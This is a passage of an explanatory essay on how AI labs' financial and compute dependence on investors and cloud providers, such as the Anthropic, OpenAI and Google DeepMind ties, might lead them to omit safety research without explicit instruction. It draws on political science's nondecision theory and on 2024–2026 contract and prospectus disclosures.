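# How a dominant investor or cloud provider could shape an AI lab's safety research without giving instructions

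## What does it mean to shape research by omission?

AI labs are the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable AI models. They need large amounts of compute, the processing power used to train, run and study models. Many rent it from the data centres of a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The provider may also hold shares in the lab and sell the lab's models to its own customers. The lab then depends on one company for capital, compute and sales.

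Labs also pay for safety research, which studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to detect or prevent it. A study may show that a safeguard fails or that a product should be withdrawn from the market, and such findings can cost an investor money as well as the lab. An investor-sensitive topic is a question whose answer could cost a particular investor or cloud provider money or damage its reputation.

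A funder shapes research by omission when a lab's dependence on it leads people there to leave out work they would otherwise have done, published or talked about, without any order from the funder. Influence by instruction is simpler, because the funder tells the lab what to study, publish or drop. A hint that both sides understand as a request also counts as instruction. Instructions usually leave evidence, such as an email, a contract clause or a witness. That influence by omission happens at AI labs is a hypothesis, and it is hard to test because it concerns things that did not happen.

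### The counterfactual

An investor has shaped a lab's research by omission if the same lab, with the same staff and budget but a different funder, would have asked different questions or published or said different things.

To judge whether a funder has shaped a lab's research by omission, the useful comparison is with a different funder who brings equal resources and has no stake in the topic. Comparing the lab to one with no funder is wrong, because a lab without money or compute does little research of any kind. Comparing one cloud provider with another may also mislead. If both sell the same services and would dislike the same findings, the lab's output would be the same under either, and the comparison would miss the effect that each has.

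Suppose a lab sells its model through the cloud platform of its largest investor. The lab's safety team could test whether the platform's filters stop dangerous requests as well as the lab's own filters do, but nobody runs the test. Perhaps the investor asked the lab not to, which would be instruction. Perhaps the lab feared losing sales if customers learned that any filter on its model lets some dangerous requests through, a commercial motive it would have under any investor. Or perhaps the team had forty ideas and only enough people to pursue six. The case is influence by omission only if the team would have run the test under an investor with no cloud business.

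Limited resources are the default explanation for an undone study. Every research group leaves most possible studies undone, so a single omission is not evidence of an investor's influence. A pattern might be, if projects that touch the investor's business are pursued less often than others of similar cost and promise.

### Nondecisions

Political scientists met the same problem in the 1960s, when they argued about who ran American cities. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, began by noting that sociologists who studied a town kept finding that a few people held the power, while political scientists kept finding that many did. In the best-known of the political scientists' studies, *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl followed decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. He found that different people prevailed in each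 area and concluded that no single elite ran the city. The political theorist Steven Lukes (1974), in *Power*, later pointed out that Dahl had looked only at groups that succeeded in getting a hearing, and never at attempts that failed.

Bachrach and Baratz argued that power has a second face, which works by limiting decisions to "safe" issues. A year later, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) developed the idea more fully. It defines a nondecision-making situation as one in which a community's dominant values, accepted rules, power relations and instruments of force prevent a grievance from growing into an issue that calls for a decision. A council that debates a smoke ordinance and then votes to reject or postpone it has made a decision. In a nondecision, the ordinance never reaches the council.

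Bachrach and Baratz take their example from Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a town they called Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances, but they knew that the town held to rural values, that it settled all its business by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals like themselves. So they kept quiet. Bachrach and Baratz note that the administrators had decided to say nothing, but nobody else had ever ruled on their complaints. This is anticipatory restraint, which means holding back because one expects a powerful party to object, before that party has said anything.

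A lab can misjudge how its investor would react. Bachrach and Baratz describe, in a footnote, a person who grudgingly does what he thinks another wants, then learns that he misread the other person or that the other never meant to punish him. A safety team could likewise shelve a project to avoid upsetting an investor who would not have minded. The team would still have acted differently under a different funder, because it would not have had this worry, yet the investor would have wanted nothing and done nothing. Finding influence by omission therefore does not establish blame. The investor may also be the one holding back. If a president sends Congress only the bills it will like, they all pass, but Bachrach and Baratz deny that this shows power over Congress. Similarly, an investor and a lab may never quarrel because the investor asks only for what the lab would accept.

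Debnam found the concept suggestive but objected in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that it conflated covert control by somebody with a general "mobilization of bias", E. E. Schattschneider's phrase for the way any organisation favours some conflicts and suppresses others. Bachrach and Baratz replied in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975) that in a stable political system the people who exercise most power are those who shape or reinforce its norms, institutions and procedures. That answers Debnam on what matters most, but it doesn't separate the two cases. They need separating for AI labs because at least the person exercising covert control knows about it, whereas a lab may avoid certain topics out of habit without anyone noticing.

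Bachrach and Baratz looked for a grievance, open or hidden, and took its absence as a sign of consensus. Lukes objected that power can also shape what people want, so that no grievance forms, and that institutions can have this effect without any individual choosing it. In a lab, this would mean that researchers came to find the investor-sensitive question dull. The same gap would appear, without anyone changing their mind, if the lab hired and funded people who already preferred other questions. Interviewers would not find a frustrated researcher in either case.

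Lukes uses the word "power" only when one party affects another against the other's interests. Identifying influence by omission does not require judging the lab's interests, since a study can be missing whether or not the lab is better off without it. But his account of what an investigator has to prove still applies. Every claim that A exercised power over B implies that B would otherwise have thought or acted differently. When the two are in open conflict, the evidence for this is already available because everyone can see what B wanted. Without conflict, the investigator has to justify the expectation that B would have acted differently and identify the mechanism by which A prevented it.

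Lukes distinguishes "effective" from "operative" power to handle cases where two causes are at work and either would have been enough. If the lab in the invented case feared both its investor's displeasure and its own loss of sales, a change of investor would have altered nothing. The counterfactual definition therefore does not count this as influence by omission, even though the fear of the investor was real and sufficient. The definition tends to miss a funder's influence in such cases, and may do so fairly often where a lab and its investor sell the same product to the same customers.

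### Gary and East Chicago

The political scientist Matthew Crenson tried to meet both demands in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). He wanted to know why some American cities took up dirty air as a political issue much later than others, or never did. As Lukes recounts it, Crenson first showed that pollution levels and the make-up of the population could not explain these differences by themselves. He then compared East Chicago and Gary, neighbouring cities in Indiana with equally bad air and similar residents. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962.

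US Steel had built Gary, and the city owed its prosperity to the company. East Chicago had several steel firms. Crenson argued that this difference accounted for much of the thirteen-year gap between the two cities. For a long time nobody in Gary raised the issue, because people expected US Steel to object and win. When activists did raise it, one recalled, company executives nodded, agreed that air pollution was terrible, and did nothing either way: "If only there had been a fight, then something might have been accomplished!" The threat of state or federal action eventually forced the city to act, and even then, on Crenson's account, US Steel influenced the content of the ordinance without taking any action on it. He attributed the early silence to the company's "mere reputation for power, unsupported by acts of power". He also wrote that the company "seldom" intervened directly in the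 policymakers' deliberations, which implies that it sometimes did.

A comparison of two cities is weak evidence, and these two also differed in their party politics. Gary had a strong party organisation, while East Chicago had none when it passed its ordinance. Party machines trade in specific favours, and clean air benefits everybody, so a strong machine might have kept the issue off the agenda without any help from US Steel. Crenson also interviewed political leaders in 51 cities. In those cities, the pollution issue tended not to flourish where industry had a reputation for power, and its chances were worse where industry kept silent. Strong parties generally held the issue back too, but where industry had a high reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances because the party could use it to bargain with industry. If that pattern held in Gary, the party machine is an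 unlikely cause of the delay, and US Steel's reputation is a more likely one.

### Can anyone study a non-event?

The defenders of Dahl's method thought the whole enterprise was misconceived. Nelson Polsby, whom Lukes quotes, argued that for every event there are infinitely many things that might have happened instead, so somebody has to choose which of them matter. He was willing to consider outcomes that a significant number of townspeople wanted and did not get, but not outcomes that an outside observer picked without regard to what the townspeople wanted, because the observer's preferences would then determine the result in advance.

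If a theory predicts that people left to themselves would demand clean air, and they do not, then either someone's power stopped them or the theory is wrong. Raymond Wolfinger saw no way to tell which. In *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971), published the same year as Crenson's book, he also observed that no scholar had yet done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions. He blamed the concept, because the data were hard or impossible to get, and the data one could get supported no sensible conclusion.

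The objection applies fully to AI labs, since a critic can name any study that a lab has not done and attribute its absence to an investor. Lukes correctly replies that the difficulty of showing an exercise of power does not prove that none occurred, but this does not help anyone who has to show one. A comparison like Crenson's is more useful. East Chicago had the same air and much the same people as Gary, and it passed a pollution rule, which gives a reason beyond Crenson's own preferences to believe that Gary might have done so too. Lukes also suggests looking for evidence in what people do when power over them relaxes, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968.

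Lukes concedes that Gary was an easy case. Hardly anyone disputes that people would rather not breathe poison, provided that clean air does not cost them their jobs, but that condition matters a great deal in a steel town. Greer (1974), in *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters*, studied water pollution in Gary under Richard Hatcher, who became mayor in 1968 after promising a local water ordinance but did not deliver one. Greer found in City Hall a "tacit fear" of controversy with US Steel, largely because officials thought the company might leave. He thought the fear had some basis, since the cost of pollution controls played a part in decisions to close older mills. The city's restraint fits the definition of influence by omission even if one sees it as a sensible trade of clean water for wages and not an effect of power, because it came from dependence on US Steel. A city with several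 large employers would have had less to fear from any one of them.

Greer also gives more ordinary reasons for the inaction. Hatcher at first controlled neither the Board of Health nor the City Council. His aides gave water a low priority, few residents pressed for action, and officials knew little about what was going into the river. Currents in Lake Michigan carried the mill's discharge away from Gary's water intake and towards Chicago's. The same administration made serious efforts against the mill's air pollution, even though fear of US Steel was presumably present there too, so that fear alone cannot explain why the city neglected water. But no ordinance followed even after Hatcher won a council majority and appointed his own health commissioner, which suggests that his lack of control was not the full explanation either. An observer who knew only that the ordinance was missing and that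 US Steel was the city's dominant employer could easily have concluded that the company's power explained the inaction, which would have been at best partly right.

### Questions, publication and criticism

Omission can occur at three points in a lab's work, and it leaves different evidence at each. The earliest is the research agenda, the set of questions to which a lab gives people, time and compute. In the invented case, the safety team never proposes to test the investor's filters, so there is no record of a proposal or a refusal. The lab can always attribute this kind of omission to limited resources, and often that is the correct explanation.

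Omission can also happen at publication. Now suppose the team has run the test, found that the filters leak, and written a draft whose contents several people know. If the lab releases its reassuring results but withholds this one because of what it shows, that is selective publication. Labs can have good reasons to withhold a finding, for instance that it would tell attackers which requests get through, and such a reason would apply under any funder. A lab that never starts awkward studies has no awkward results to withhold, so a record of withholding nothing may reflect a narrow research agenda.

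The third is criticism. An engineer who has seen the draft thinks the investor is selling an unsafe service, but says nothing to managers, journalists or a legislative committee that asks about it. Speaking up takes no compute and hardly any budget, so a lack of resources explains little of the silence. The reason may be loyalty or a confidentiality agreement, or the engineer may have talked to a colleague and concluded that the leak was minor.

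## How much do AI labs depend on their investors and cloud providers?

Officials in Gary feared US Steel because the city had no other employer of its size. A lab would have a similar reason to be cautious only if losing its investor or cloud provider would seriously harm it.

A large cloud provider can be tied to a lab in four ways. It can own equity in the lab, supply its compute and sell the lab's products through a marketplace, an online catalogue where business customers buy software on their cloud account. The provider earns a fee on these sales. It may also compete with the lab by selling its own AI models.

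An investor cannot easily take back money it has paid for shares, so equity gives it little leverage over a lab unless the shares carry votes or the lab needs more money. A cloud provider that supplies compute or sells the lab's models has more leverage because the lab needs compute and sales continuously. Its threat to withdraw them is more credible if it has its own models, because it could use the chips for those models and offer them to the lab's customers.

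### Why replaceability matters more than size

Resource dependence theory, set out by the organisational theorists Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), describes when outsiders can get an organisation to do what they want. Pfeffer and Salancik argued that an organisation depends on a supplier to the extent that it needs the resource, that the supplier controls who gets it and how they use it, and that few others can provide it. Need depends partly on how much of the resource the organisation uses and partly on whether it could carry on without it. For example, an office spends little on electricity but can do almost nothing when the power fails.

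A cloud provider's power over a lab depends less on how much the lab pays it than on how soon, and at what price, the lab could get the same compute elsewhere. A bakery may spend half its budget on flour and still ignore its miller's opinions because three other mills could deliver tomorrow, yet put up with a lot from the only mechanic who can repair its oven.

Suppliers also depend on their customers. According to Pfeffer and Salancik, power comes from one side depending more on the other. If ending the relationship would hurt both sides equally, neither gains much by threatening to leave.

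Pfeffer and Salancik wanted to explain how organisations respond to demands, but an investor or cloud provider can influence a lab without making any. Their theory can help identify labs that have reason to hold back, but it cannot establish that anyone does. Researchers also act on what they believe about their lab's alternatives to its current investors and cloud providers, and few of them will have read the contracts.

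### The first detailed look at the contracts

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. A year later, the agency's technology staff reported their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then, according to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Anthropic had received investments of $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google.

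Much of this money was due to return to the investors as spending on their cloud services. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, not counting any commitment tied to Amazon's second $4 billion investment, and at least $3 billion with Google, more than Google had invested. The FTC staff called this "circular spending". One provider said publicly that separate teams handled the investment and the cloud contract, but documents from several of the companies suggested that they saw the two as linked. One provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

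One provider reasoned internally that if its partner ran out of money, it could rent the hardware to someone else or use it itself. The labs had fewer alternatives. OpenAI had used Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider since 2019. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also design AI chips that customers can use only through their clouds, and software that runs on one type of chip may not run on another.

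At least one contract also let the provider's executives consult with the lab or advise it, and at least one entitled the provider to advance notice of important decisions. In at least one case, the lab could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on the provider's platform, so a provider that was not ready could delay the release. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. One provider saw weekly figures on its partner's revenue.

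The staff cautioned that providers had used their rights to differing extents, and that some rights could affect a lab's daily work more than others. They anonymised most of the terms, so readers cannot tell which lab had granted which right, and they redacted the subject on which one provider had input. A right to advance notice could lead managers to hold back even if the provider never objects, because they know the provider will hear of a decision early. But a provider with no interest in the lab's research would also leave its rights unused, and the report does not help readers tell the two cases apart.

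The FTC's five commissioners did not all endorse the whole report. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, welcomed the new detail about the partnerships but rejected the final part, where the staff discussed possible effects on competition. She wrote that the report "leaves no doubt" that the three cloud companies play a significant role in shaping AI products and markets. She also wanted to know whether contracts between such companies contain design requirements that restrict free speech in consumer products, which would be influence by instruction.

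### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's ties are now easier to examine than those of other labs, because it first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to disclose its main contracts and risks. The first public version of its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), dates from 26 October, and several amendments followed. Even these records have gaps. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the amendment of 10 November with what Anthropic's suppliers, investors and hosts had filed that year. Only four of the eighteen ties were named in both sides' filings. The prospectus did not name Akamai, a cloud company to which Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion.

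*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the final prospectus for its ownership figures. Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic and Google holds 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. Amazon also holds notes, which are loans it can convert into shares, and converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%. It can convert them only while its stake is no higher than 12%. Amazon can already be above that limit because the limit applies only to conversions. Amazon "chose not to waive" the limit for the listing, so it apparently could have waived it, and the limit therefore gives Anthropic little protection against a larger Amazon stake.

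An investor has more leverage from money it has promised but not yet paid than from money it has already spent. Contracts attached to Anthropic's October filing let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Amazon's funding depends on compute capacity milestones, and at the end of June it had $15 billion left to provide under a $20 billion facility, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic redacted the revenue targets, so outsiders cannot judge how hard they are to meet.

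A revenue target set by Google could discourage research that might reduce sales, even if Google took no interest in that research. A pension fund's target could do the same, so any such effect would come from the terms of the investment and would not be evidence of Google's other interests. The effect would be weaker at a lab that could do without the next payment.

The compute contracts are larger than the investments. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum amounts in the amendment of 2 November. Anthropic must pay these whether or not it uses the capacity. Microsoft, the newest of the three investors, originally agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of compute (The Next Web, *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*).

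| Cloud provider | Invested in Anthropic | Minimum compute spending | Contract period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about $33 billion, including $10 billion at the listing | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | about $18 billion | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | up to $5 billion, plus shares bought at the listing | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |

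Anthropic has promised to spend about six times as much with Amazon as Amazon has invested in it. Most of that money will have to come from customers or other investors, so "circular spending" no longer describes the arrangement well. Spread evenly over the length of the contracts, the three minimum commitments come to roughly $34 billion a year, about half of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace.

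These contracts make it harder for Anthropic to change suppliers, but they also make it harder for suppliers to withdraw. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference, so moving work to another supplier would mean paying twice. It can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. A provider that has sold capacity for seven or ten years cannot easily withhold it because of a paper it dislikes. However, Lichtenberg reports a warning in the prospectus that providers may put their own compute needs, or those of other customers, first. Delaying new capacity would be a more plausible form of pressure than cutting off existing capacity, and harder to distinguish from an ordinary shortage.

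Anthropic's dependence on cloud providers for sales rose quickly but may have started to fall. Cloud marketplaces brought in 11% of its revenue in 2023. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, by 龙, puts the share at 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, based on a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters obtained. EconoTimes reports 48% for the first half of 2026. But the final prospectus gives 44% for the first nine months of 2026, which implies a share of only about 40% in the third quarter.

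Amazon and Google reportedly kept about 16 cents of every dollar customers spent on Anthropic's models through their platforms in 2025, and were collecting 60% of the money customers owed Anthropic at the end of that year. Anthropic presents the arrangement as an advantage, because the providers' sales teams reach customers it could not easily reach itself. If one marketplace dropped its models, some customers would buy them directly or through another cloud, so the total share overstates what any single provider could take away.

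Google sells its Gemini models to many of the companies that Anthropic wants as customers, and Amazon sells models called Nova. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", creating conflicts of interest that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It also warned that these partners could see its prices and might learn things about its operations that would help their own products. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue, so the warning is good evidence that the conflicts exist, but not that they have affected anything. The examples Lichtenberg quotes concern compute, pricing and rival products, not research.

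### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI at first depended more heavily on one company, Microsoft, but has since become less dependent on it. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, and the two companies announced new terms. Microsoft held about 27% of the new company, a stake then worth around $135 billion, and OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In exchange for this and other concessions, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's new compute contracts before competitors could. Within a week, OpenAI had signed a $38 billion compute contract with Amazon.

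OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft is larger than any of Anthropic's minimum commitments. Even so, Microsoft probably lost some of its power over OpenAI when it gave up its right of first refusal, because OpenAI can now more easily take new projects to other providers.

Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It had long had rights it could fall back on if OpenAI failed. FTC staff quoted its chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying during OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023 that if OpenAI vanished overnight, Microsoft would still have "all of the rights to continue the innovation". Nadella had every reason to sound confident that week, and owning the rights to a model doesn't guarantee the ability to build the next one. Still, few customers hold a licence to continue a supplier's work without the supplier.

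OpenAI's newer backers have weakened Microsoft's position further. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, led a funding round of up to $40 billion in 2025. The useful comparison is a funder with ample money and no cloud platform to protect. SoftBank comes closer to that than Microsoft does, although it has also invested in data centres for OpenAI. In early 2026, Amazon made a deal with OpenAI worth up to $50 billion, according to heise's *Anthropic*, an article about Amazon's similar agreement with Anthropic two months later.

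The cloud providers have also diversified, and Amazon and Microsoft now each have a large interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic. This makes each lab easier for them to replace, at least as a customer for chips and a source of models to sell. It could also make more research topics sensitive for investors. A study by Anthropic that found a dangerous flaw in OpenAI's models could now cost two of Anthropic's own shareholders money, whereas before it would only have embarrassed a rival.

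Google DeepMind has all four ties to a single company, Google, which owns it. Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014 and combined it with its own research group, Google Brain, in 2023. The lab gets its capital and compute from Google and reaches customers through Google's products, so it cannot turn to a rival supplier or leave its parent, although its staff can resign. Google also depends heavily on the lab, which develops the Gemini models, and that may give senior researchers some bargaining power.

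If dependence alone caused omissions, they should be most common at Google DeepMind. They would also be hard to recognise there. Google's managers have the authority to decide what their employees study, so a missing project may simply reflect a choice they were entitled to make. Google also has no arm's-length contract with its lab, so outsiders have less to read than they do about Anthropic.

### The case against strong dependence

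Capital is the easiest of these resources for Anthropic to replace. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and $131.9 billion three months later. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that this is nearly all of the $141 billion it had ever raised. The listing was to bring in another $81.3 billion. A company with that much money, and with shares that anyone can buy, does not need to please a particular investor to survive the year.

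Anthropic also has large obligations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the amount due in the twelve months after September at $70.7 billion. Anthropic could pay at that rate for almost two years from its existing cash, even with no sales. It would then need revenue or new funding, but it would have had ample time to look for other investors.

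Anthropic also has several suppliers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for only about 31% of the $895.4 billion in compute and infrastructure commitments that Sean counted in early November. Rolfes, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, thinks Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller lab because it deliberately spread its compute across these three, SpaceX and others. But the 31% understates Google's part because it leaves out a further purchase of Google's own AI chips for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic estimates at $125 billion to $150 billion. Broadcom, another large supplier, helps Google design those chips.

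Rolfes adds that having a contract for capacity is different from having a data centre with power and permits. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from others would arrive later than planned. When every supplier is running late, having five helps a customer less than it seems to, because if the customer falls out with one, the others have no spare machines to offer.

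Replacing compute quickly appears to be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, says short-term compute purchases caused Anthropic's move from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third. Compute took 58% of Anthropic's revenue in that quarter. So a lab with enough money can find capacity in a hurry, but it may have to give up its profit to do so. Of the four ties, losing compute supply would probably hurt a lab most, and the danger is greatest in the months before it can build or rent an alternative.

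Amazon and Google cannot use their shares to elect directors or outvote Anthropic's founders, which removes one obvious way to give the lab instructions. But a provider could still influence a lab without votes, through its control over chips and marketplace listings, or because the lab avoids research it expects the provider to dislike.

Finally, the investors also depend on Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon gained $62.9 billion from its stakes in private companies, chiefly Anthropic, between January and September 2026. Alphabet has reported a $117 billion gain on its own Anthropic stake. Anthropic's minimum commitment equals about 19% of the $578 billion in future business that Amazon's cloud division had under contract at the end of September. If Amazon slowed deliveries to punish the lab, it would damage both an investment and one of its largest orders. US Steel could threaten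 to close its old mills in Gary and make steel elsewhere, but Amazon could not replace its Anthropic stake, though its investment in OpenAI would soften the loss.

This mutual dependence makes a threat less likely, but it gives the investors more reason to care about what the lab publishes. At the listing price, Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. A safety finding that lowered Anthropic's value by 1% would cost them about $3 billion combined. Every other shareholder would lose in the same proportion, including Anthropic's staff, so staff would have a reason to hesitate to publish it even if no cloud provider had invested.

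## How can money affect which safety questions a lab asks?

Researchers and their managers decide what a lab studies, and most of them never deal with an investor. Even without an instruction, an investor's interests could affect their choices through how the lab divides compute, whom it hires and promotes, or whether researchers can use data and equipment that only the cloud provider has. Managers could also avoid some questions because they expect an objection. Each of these would leave different evidence, mostly in records that labs keep private.

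### Which questions might an investor dislike?

These routes matter for a lab's independence only if some safety questions threaten an investor more than others. The table lists four questions that might especially threaten a cloud provider that also sells the lab's model. These are hypotheses, and the last column gives a reason a lab might neglect each topic no matter who its investor is.

| Possible investor-sensitive topic | How a finding could hurt the provider | Another reason for neglect |
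|---|---|---|
| Security in the provider's data centres | Customers learn that thieves could copy a model from its servers | Publishing a flaw helps thieves |
| Harms from products that resell the model | The provider has to change or withdraw a product | The lab sees little of how those products behave |
| Market concentration | Regulators gain evidence for restricting its partnerships | Economists outside the lab can study it |
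| Slower deployment | The provider has fewer new models to sell | The lab loses sales too |

Providers may welcome some of this research. A provider wants to know about holes in its own security, and might gladly pay for the work if it heard the results first.

Slowing down AI is a doubtful case too. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs in September 2026 to coordinate a slowdown. Amazon and Google were already among Anthropic's largest investors. Some slowdowns might suit a cloud provider. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that labs move compute from capability research, which makes models more powerful, to customers and safety research. In its illustration, capability research falls from 64% of a lab's compute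 to 19%, while the customers' share rises from 19% to 51%. The lab would use as many chips as before, and the provider could sell more of the lab's services. A study that recommended holding back a finished model for six months would be more likely to cost the provider money.

### Compute allocation

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two.

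Suppose a safety experiment needs 1,000 chips for thirty days, or 720,000 chip-hours. If customers would pay $3 for each of those hours, the experiment costs the lab about $2.2 million in lost sales. The manager can estimate that loss, but probably not the value of what the experiment might reveal. If an investor won't make its next payment until the lab reaches a revenue target, losing those sales could cost the lab even more. So the manager offers 100 chips, and the researcher picks a question that 100 chips can answer and asks for only 100 the next quarter.

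This pressure falls on every expensive experiment, whatever its subject, so refusals by themselves would not implicate the provider's cloud business.

The evidence would be a log of compute requests that records the purpose of each, the decision and the reason for it. Refusals concentrated just before a revenue deadline would probably be due to the revenue target, while refusals that fell mainly on investor-sensitive topics throughout the year would be better explained by the provider's own business interests.

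### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised to give the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people.

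Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never got the promised compute. The team received far less through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had kept it from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

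Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on when the compute was due and whose use of it counted. The same source said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. If most of it was to come in the fourth year, little was due when the team dissolved after ten months. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could argue that compute used by other teams counted. Still, all of Kahn's sources agreed that the team had received nothing close to 20%, and OpenAI did not respond to the article. The sources were anonymous, and people close to a team that lost out may remember the requests that were refused better than those that were granted.

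Leike wrote after resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Together with the refused requests, this is fairly good evidence that commercial priorities were limiting safety research at OpenAI, but not that an investor was responsible. The sources blamed OpenAI's own executives. Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, had no obvious reason to dislike the team's subject, since research on controlling a future superintelligence was unlikely to reflect badly on its cloud business. OpenAI would also have wanted to sell products with any other investor.

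Internal politics may explain some of the refusals. In November 2023, Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost its only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Five sources said the compute shortage then got worse. Another said it had existed from the start, in which case the conflict over Altman explains less. OpenAI's leaders may also have thought the team's research was a poor use of compute. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach to safety that relied more on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones.

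In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models and said that new safety monitoring added about 20% in compute overhead, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. So a lab under commercial pressure can spend heavily on safety when its managers think it necessary. But monitoring helps a lab keep using its models, and a lab that pays for it might still refuse compute for a study that could lead it to withdraw a product.

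### Hiring and promotion

Researchers with more compute finish more experiments and publish more papers. Managers promote them, and they then help hire new staff, often choosing people who share their interests. If compute goes more readily to topics an investor likes, the staff will gradually come to prefer those topics too, even if nobody involved thinks about the investor.

Suppose fifty researchers study topics an investor likes and fifty study topics that are sensitive for the investor. If the first group grows by 10% a year and the second stays the same size, the second group's share of the researchers after *t* years is 1 / (1 + 1.1^*t*).

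| | Favoured topics | Sensitive topics | Sensitive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After 5 years | 81 | 50 | 38% |
| After 10 years | 130 | 50 | 28% |

Nobody has refused a project, and the sensitive group does as much work as before. The loss appears only in comparison with a lab that shared its growth equally, which would have about 90 people on the sensitive topics after ten years, about 40 more than this one. A smaller difference in growth would be hard to notice. If the sensitive group grew by 8% a year and the other group by 10%, the sensitive share would still be 45% after ten years.

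The arithmetic doesn't explain why one group grows faster. Its topics may be more urgent or more promising, in which case a funder with no stake in them would support the same growth.

A shift in which safety questions a lab studies would show up in its staff records, as changes in headcounts, job offers and promotions for each topic over several years. Outsiders mostly see departures. Fortune (2024) named eight people who left OpenAI after Sutskever and Leike, including the cofounder John Schulman. However, a list of departures does not show whom the lab hired instead, and a researcher who leaves may continue the same work at another lab.

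### How a field can go wrong without corruption

Selection can also lead honest researchers to a false conclusion, as the philosophers Holman and Bruner (2017) argued in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*. Their example is a class of drugs for irregular heartbeat. Irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, so doctors expected the drugs to prevent attacks and prescribed them widely. In 1989, a randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

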